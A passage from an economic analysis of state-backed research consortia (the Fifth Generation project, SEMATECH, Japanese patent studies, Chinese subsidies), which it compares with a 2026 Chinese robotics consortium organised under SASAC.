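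The Times also credits it with training hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives a figure of about 100 young engineers. If ICOT had 100 places and replaced its staff every three or four years, it would have trained around 300 people. A total in the thousands would have to include many people who never worked at ICOT.

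The official evaluation did little to settle the dispute. Shapiro (1992), a computer scientist whom ICOT invited to its evaluation workshop, described one logic programming specialist after another praising the project and urging MITI to extend it. These specialists understood the work best, but they also stood to benefit most if it continued.

### SEMATECH

Fourteen American chip companies, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, founded SEMATECH in 1987, when they were losing customers to Japanese companies. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) puts its annual budget at roughly $200 million, with just under half from the Department of Defense. Each member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with $20 million in sales would have paid 5%, and one with $3 billion only 0.5%. Several small companies said they could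 not afford to join.

SEMATECH bought manufacturing equipment, tested it at a site in Austin, Texas, and passed what it learned to members. It did not design or sell chips. One of its first priorities was to narrow the lines on a chip in steps from 0.80 to 0.25 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). More than half of its 400 technical staff were on loan from member companies for six to 30 months, and executives said this contact was the best way to spread the technology. According to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*, about 80% of the research money went to projects meant to give usable results within one to three years.

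SEMATECH's spending on projects with equipment makers rose from less than $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million of its $233 million budget in 1991. Three members left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that the consortium had stopped developing better processes and was handing out grants to suppliers.

American chip makers recovered in these years. Intel contributed about $17 million a year to the consortium and believed that better production had saved it $200 million to $300 million. But the dollar had also fallen, the United States had signed a chip trade agreement with Japan, and demand was moving from memory chips to microprocessors, where American companies were stronger. Irwin and Klenow think these changes may explain most of the recovery.

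### Members' research spending

To separate SEMATECH's effect from everything else, Irwin and Klenow used the accounts of 71 American chip companies from 1970 to 1993. Only six of the 14 members were among them, because the sample covered companies whose main business was chips. Irwin and Klenow estimated

research ÷ sales = a × membership + b × last year's ratio + company, year and age effects

The company effects account for firms that always spend heavily on research, and the year effects account for industry-wide booms and slumps. The coefficient *a* then measures how a company's research spending changed when it was a member, compared with the change at non-members over the same years.

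SEMATECH members' research spending was between 1.0 and 1.8 percentage points of sales lower than it would otherwise have been. Using 1.4 points, Irwin and Klenow calculate that SEMATECH cut research spending by about $300 million a year, or 9% of the industry's total. They interpret the drop as companies no longer paying separately for the same research. If so, the country would have spent $200 million less for the same knowledge, after subtracting the government's $100 million.

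Their model shows how that could happen:

effective research = own research + (1 + s) × u × members' pooled contributions

Here *s* is the amount the government adds to each dollar from members, and *u* is the amount of a member's own research that a dollar of consortium research replaces. If 14 equal members each pay 1% of sales and the government matches them, the pool equals 28% of one member's sales. Each member can then cut its total research spending, including dues, by 28*u* − 1 percent of sales. A cut of 1.4 percentage points means that *u* is about 0.09, so a consortium dollar would replace about 9 cents of research at each company, or about $1.20 across all 14. This is a rough figure because dues were capped, so large members paid less than 1%.

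The comparison with outsiders could mislead because companies chose whether to join, and those that did may have been about to slow their research spending anyway. SEMATECH may also have affected the outsiders. Until late 1991, equipment makers had to wait a year before selling outsiders machines developed with its help. If outsiders spent more on research to make up for this, the gap between the two groups would have grown even if members saved nothing. When Irwin and Klenow asked the members, only five replied. Two said SEMATECH had let them spend less, and three said it had made no difference.

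Irwin and Klenow also looked at productivity, but it varied too much from year to year to show any effect. They add that such savings are a weak argument for a subsidy, because companies have every reason to share research that saves them money. SEMATECH announced in 1994 that it would give up its Defense Department funding by 1997.

### Patents from Japanese consortia

Finding out which designs work best requires comparing many consortia. In *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, Branstetter and Sakakibara used data on about 145 consortia that the Japanese government sponsored between 1980 and 1992. The Japanese Patent Office helped them match each consortium's goals to patent classes. They then counted members' patents in those classes before, during and after the project, and compared the counts with those of similar companies that had not joined.

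The estimated effect depends heavily on the comparison. In a looser test, members filed about 40% to 75% more patents than similar outsiders in each of the first six years. But they were already about 60% ahead in the year the consortium started, before joint research could have produced much, so the government probably picked companies that were about to patent more anyway. In the strictest test, which compares each company with its own record as well as with outsiders, the gain was only about 5%.

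A gain of 5% would be too small to notice at a single company. A robot maker that files 200 patents a year would file 210, and its total probably varies by more than that for other reasons. Patents are also only a rough measure of useful work. The National Academies describe a later Japanese chip consortium, ASET, whose projects led to 246 patent applications and 1,288 technical disclosures but were little appreciated.

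Branstetter and Sakakibara found that members' lead shrank from the sixth to the eighth year, when many consortia were ending, and then grew again. Until 1990 the government usually required patents from joint work to belong to the consortium, so companies had a reason to hold back good ideas until it closed. They may also have needed time to develop what they had learned.

Consortia did better when their members worked on similar technology. Branstetter and Sakakibara measured similarity by comparing the mix of patents at each pair of companies, on a scale from 0 (no fields in common) to 1 (the same mix). For example, a company with three patents in motors and four in sensors scores 0.8 when compared with a company that has patents only in sensors. The average in the sample was 0.47.

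Basic research helped as well. Research managers rated how basic each project was on a five-point scale, and a rating half a point higher went with about a third more growth in patents. Consortia whose members sold competing products tended to do worse, but this result disappeared in some tests. Neither a central laboratory nor a larger budget made a clear difference. Branstetter and Sakakibara conclude that design matters more than money, though they acknowledge that their poor data on research spending could have hidden an effect of larger budgets.

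*Japanese Research Consortia* (1997) found that companies that joined consortia often spent more on research, whereas SEMATECH's members spent less. The two results could both be right, because new basic research gives a company more to follow up, while sharing equipment tests saves it from repeating them.

### Subsidies and productivity in China

Research on Chinese subsidies gives less reason for optimism. Branstetter, Li and Ren (2022), in *Picking Winners?*, studied companies listed on China's stock exchanges. Since 2007, these companies have had to disclose the cash subsidies they receive, and the total rose from $4 billion that year to $29 billion in 2018. State-owned firms received 70% of the total in 2015, according to an earlier study the paper cites.

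Branstetter and colleagues used a language model to sort the subsidies by purpose, then compared them with each firm's productivity, or how much it produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Less productive firms received more, and their productivity grew more slowly afterwards. Subsidies for research or new equipment did not help productivity either. Employment rose with subsidies, which suggests officials were partly paying for jobs. SCCEI's *Do Government Subsidies Promote Productivity Growth in China?*, a Stanford University brief on the published version, adds that firm size was the best predictor of whether a firm received a subsidy.

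This does not prove that subsidies made firms worse. Governments may give money to firms that are already in trouble, and Branstetter and colleagues call their analysis largely descriptive. The analysis also leaves out cheap loans, tax breaks and government purchases, which may matter more to a central SOE than cash.

Studies of a Chinese fund for small technology companies reached different conclusions depending on their method. Branstetter and colleagues cite one that matched grant recipients with similar companies that received none, and found that grants led to more patents, new products and exports. Another used the fund's internal records to compare applicants just above the cutoff for a grant with those just below it, and found no effect on patents or survival. The second method is usually more convincing, because companies close to the cutoff differ little except in whether they received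 a grant.

Howell (2017), in *Picking 'winners' in China*, finds that subsidies promoted innovation in China's higher-technology industries but reduced firms' economic performance. Companies can also inflate their research figures. Branstetter and colleagues cite a study of a Chinese tax break for firms that spend enough on research, which found that a substantial part of the reported spending was relabeled from other expenses. Officials who judge a consortium by its members' research budgets would risk counting relabeled expenses too.

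In contrasting Chinese chip subsidies with the VLSI project, METI estimates that government support was at most 0.3% to 0.5% of sales for the Japanese companies, against 1.3% to 4.1% for Chinese chip companies between 2009 and 2017. But the Japanese companies' sales included computers and many other products. Sigurdson estimates that the project's funds were 3% to 4% of the companies' chip sales in its early years. If the government paid 40% to 50% of that, its support was 1.2% to 2% of chip sales, which overlaps with the Chinese range.

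Comparisons between firms also miss benefits that spread to everyone. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024, revised February 2026) points out that subsidies can even help other countries when an industry's benefits cross borders.

### How the February consortium compares

| | VLSI project | Fifth Generation | SEMATECH | February consortium |
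|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Finer circuits, mainly for memory chips | Reasoning computer with 1,000 processors | Lines narrowed from 0.80 to 0.25 microns | Five priorities without published measures |
| Funding | Companies paid at least half | Government paid | Companies paid about half | Not published |
| Joint site | Yes | Yes | Yes | None announced |
| Main members | Rival chip makers | Computer and telecom companies, national laboratories | Rival chip makers | State firms, private companies, universities, research institutes |

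A consortium's target needs to be both precise and shared by its customers. The Fifth Generation project's target was as precise as either chip consortium's, but few computer buyers wanted more logical inferences per second, whereas chip buyers already wanted denser chips. For robots, the nearest equivalent to line width in chips is the success rate at a particular job, such as the 99% specified in the government's workplace-training form for a robot plugging in battery connectors. The February consortium could adopt targets like this for 10 or 20 jobs, and these shared tests would stay useful whichever design of robot model won. Committing to one design, as ICOT committed to logic programming, would be risky because developers have not yet settled on an approach.

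Central SOEs seem well suited to cooperation, since a grid company and an oil company rarely compete for customers. But they may also have little technology in common, and in Japan's consortia, technological similarity mattered more than rivalry. A project on inspection robots for refineries, substations and gas pipelines would suit them because the owners have similar technical problems and different customers. Robot makers are harder to bring together because they compete with each other. Companies in the VLSI project handled this by sharing work on manufacturing and developing their own products separately. Robot makers could similarly share safety tests, data formats and wear tests on joints, but keep their models private.

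Most of the consortium's priorities are close to the market rather than basic research: finding uses for robots, coordinating the industry and arranging finance. Judging by the Japanese results, the gain in patents would therefore be small. SEMATECH is the better precedent for applied work, and its likely benefit was lower cost. If ten state firms each plan to test the same robot dog for explosion safety, sharing one test could avoid the other nine. That saving would be worthwhile, though it would not show up in a count of inventions.

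The consortium has not published its rules on intellectual property, and the delay in Japanese patents shows why those rules matter. If the consortium claims everything that members produce together, they may save their best ideas for later, but if each member keeps everything, there is little to share. SEMATECH at first licensed its knowledge only to members for two years, and later dropped the restriction. A similar head start would give robot makers a reason to contribute without shutting everyone else out for long.

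Even a consortium with most of these features can disappoint. Europe's JESSI chip programme began in 1989 with an initial budget of about $3.5 billion and included chip makers, their customers, equipment suppliers and universities. It produced useful equipment and chip designs, but Sigurdson reports that Europe's share of the market fell in the first half of the 1990s.

The comparison with chip consortia is limited in at least two ways. VLSI and SEMATECH brought together companies that made the same product, while the February consortium combines robot makers with firms that might buy from them. The February consortium's most valuable contribution may also be access to sites such as a substation or a mine, which neither econometric study measured. SEMATECH became more like the February consortium when it shifted its focus from its own research to its suppliers, but its members disagreed about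 whether this was an improvement.

The other difference is ownership. SEMATECH's members could leave on two years' notice, so those that stayed presumably thought the dues were worth paying. A central SOE would find it awkward to leave a body set up under SASAC's guidance, because SASAC also assesses its executives. Continued membership is therefore weak evidence that the consortium is useful to state firms. Private members' decisions to stay or leave would be stronger evidence, especially if they had to pay.

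Economists could eventually test the consortium much as Branstetter and Sakakibara tested the Japanese ones, by comparing members with similar companies outside it before and after February 2026. They would need to know which companies are members and when each joined. With only one consortium to study, they would also struggle to detect an effect of 5%. SASAC could make a better test possible by inviting more robot makers to apply for places at state firms' sites than it has room for, then choosing among the qualified applicants by lottery. Comparing the companies that won places with those that missed out would give a fairly good estimate of the effect of access.
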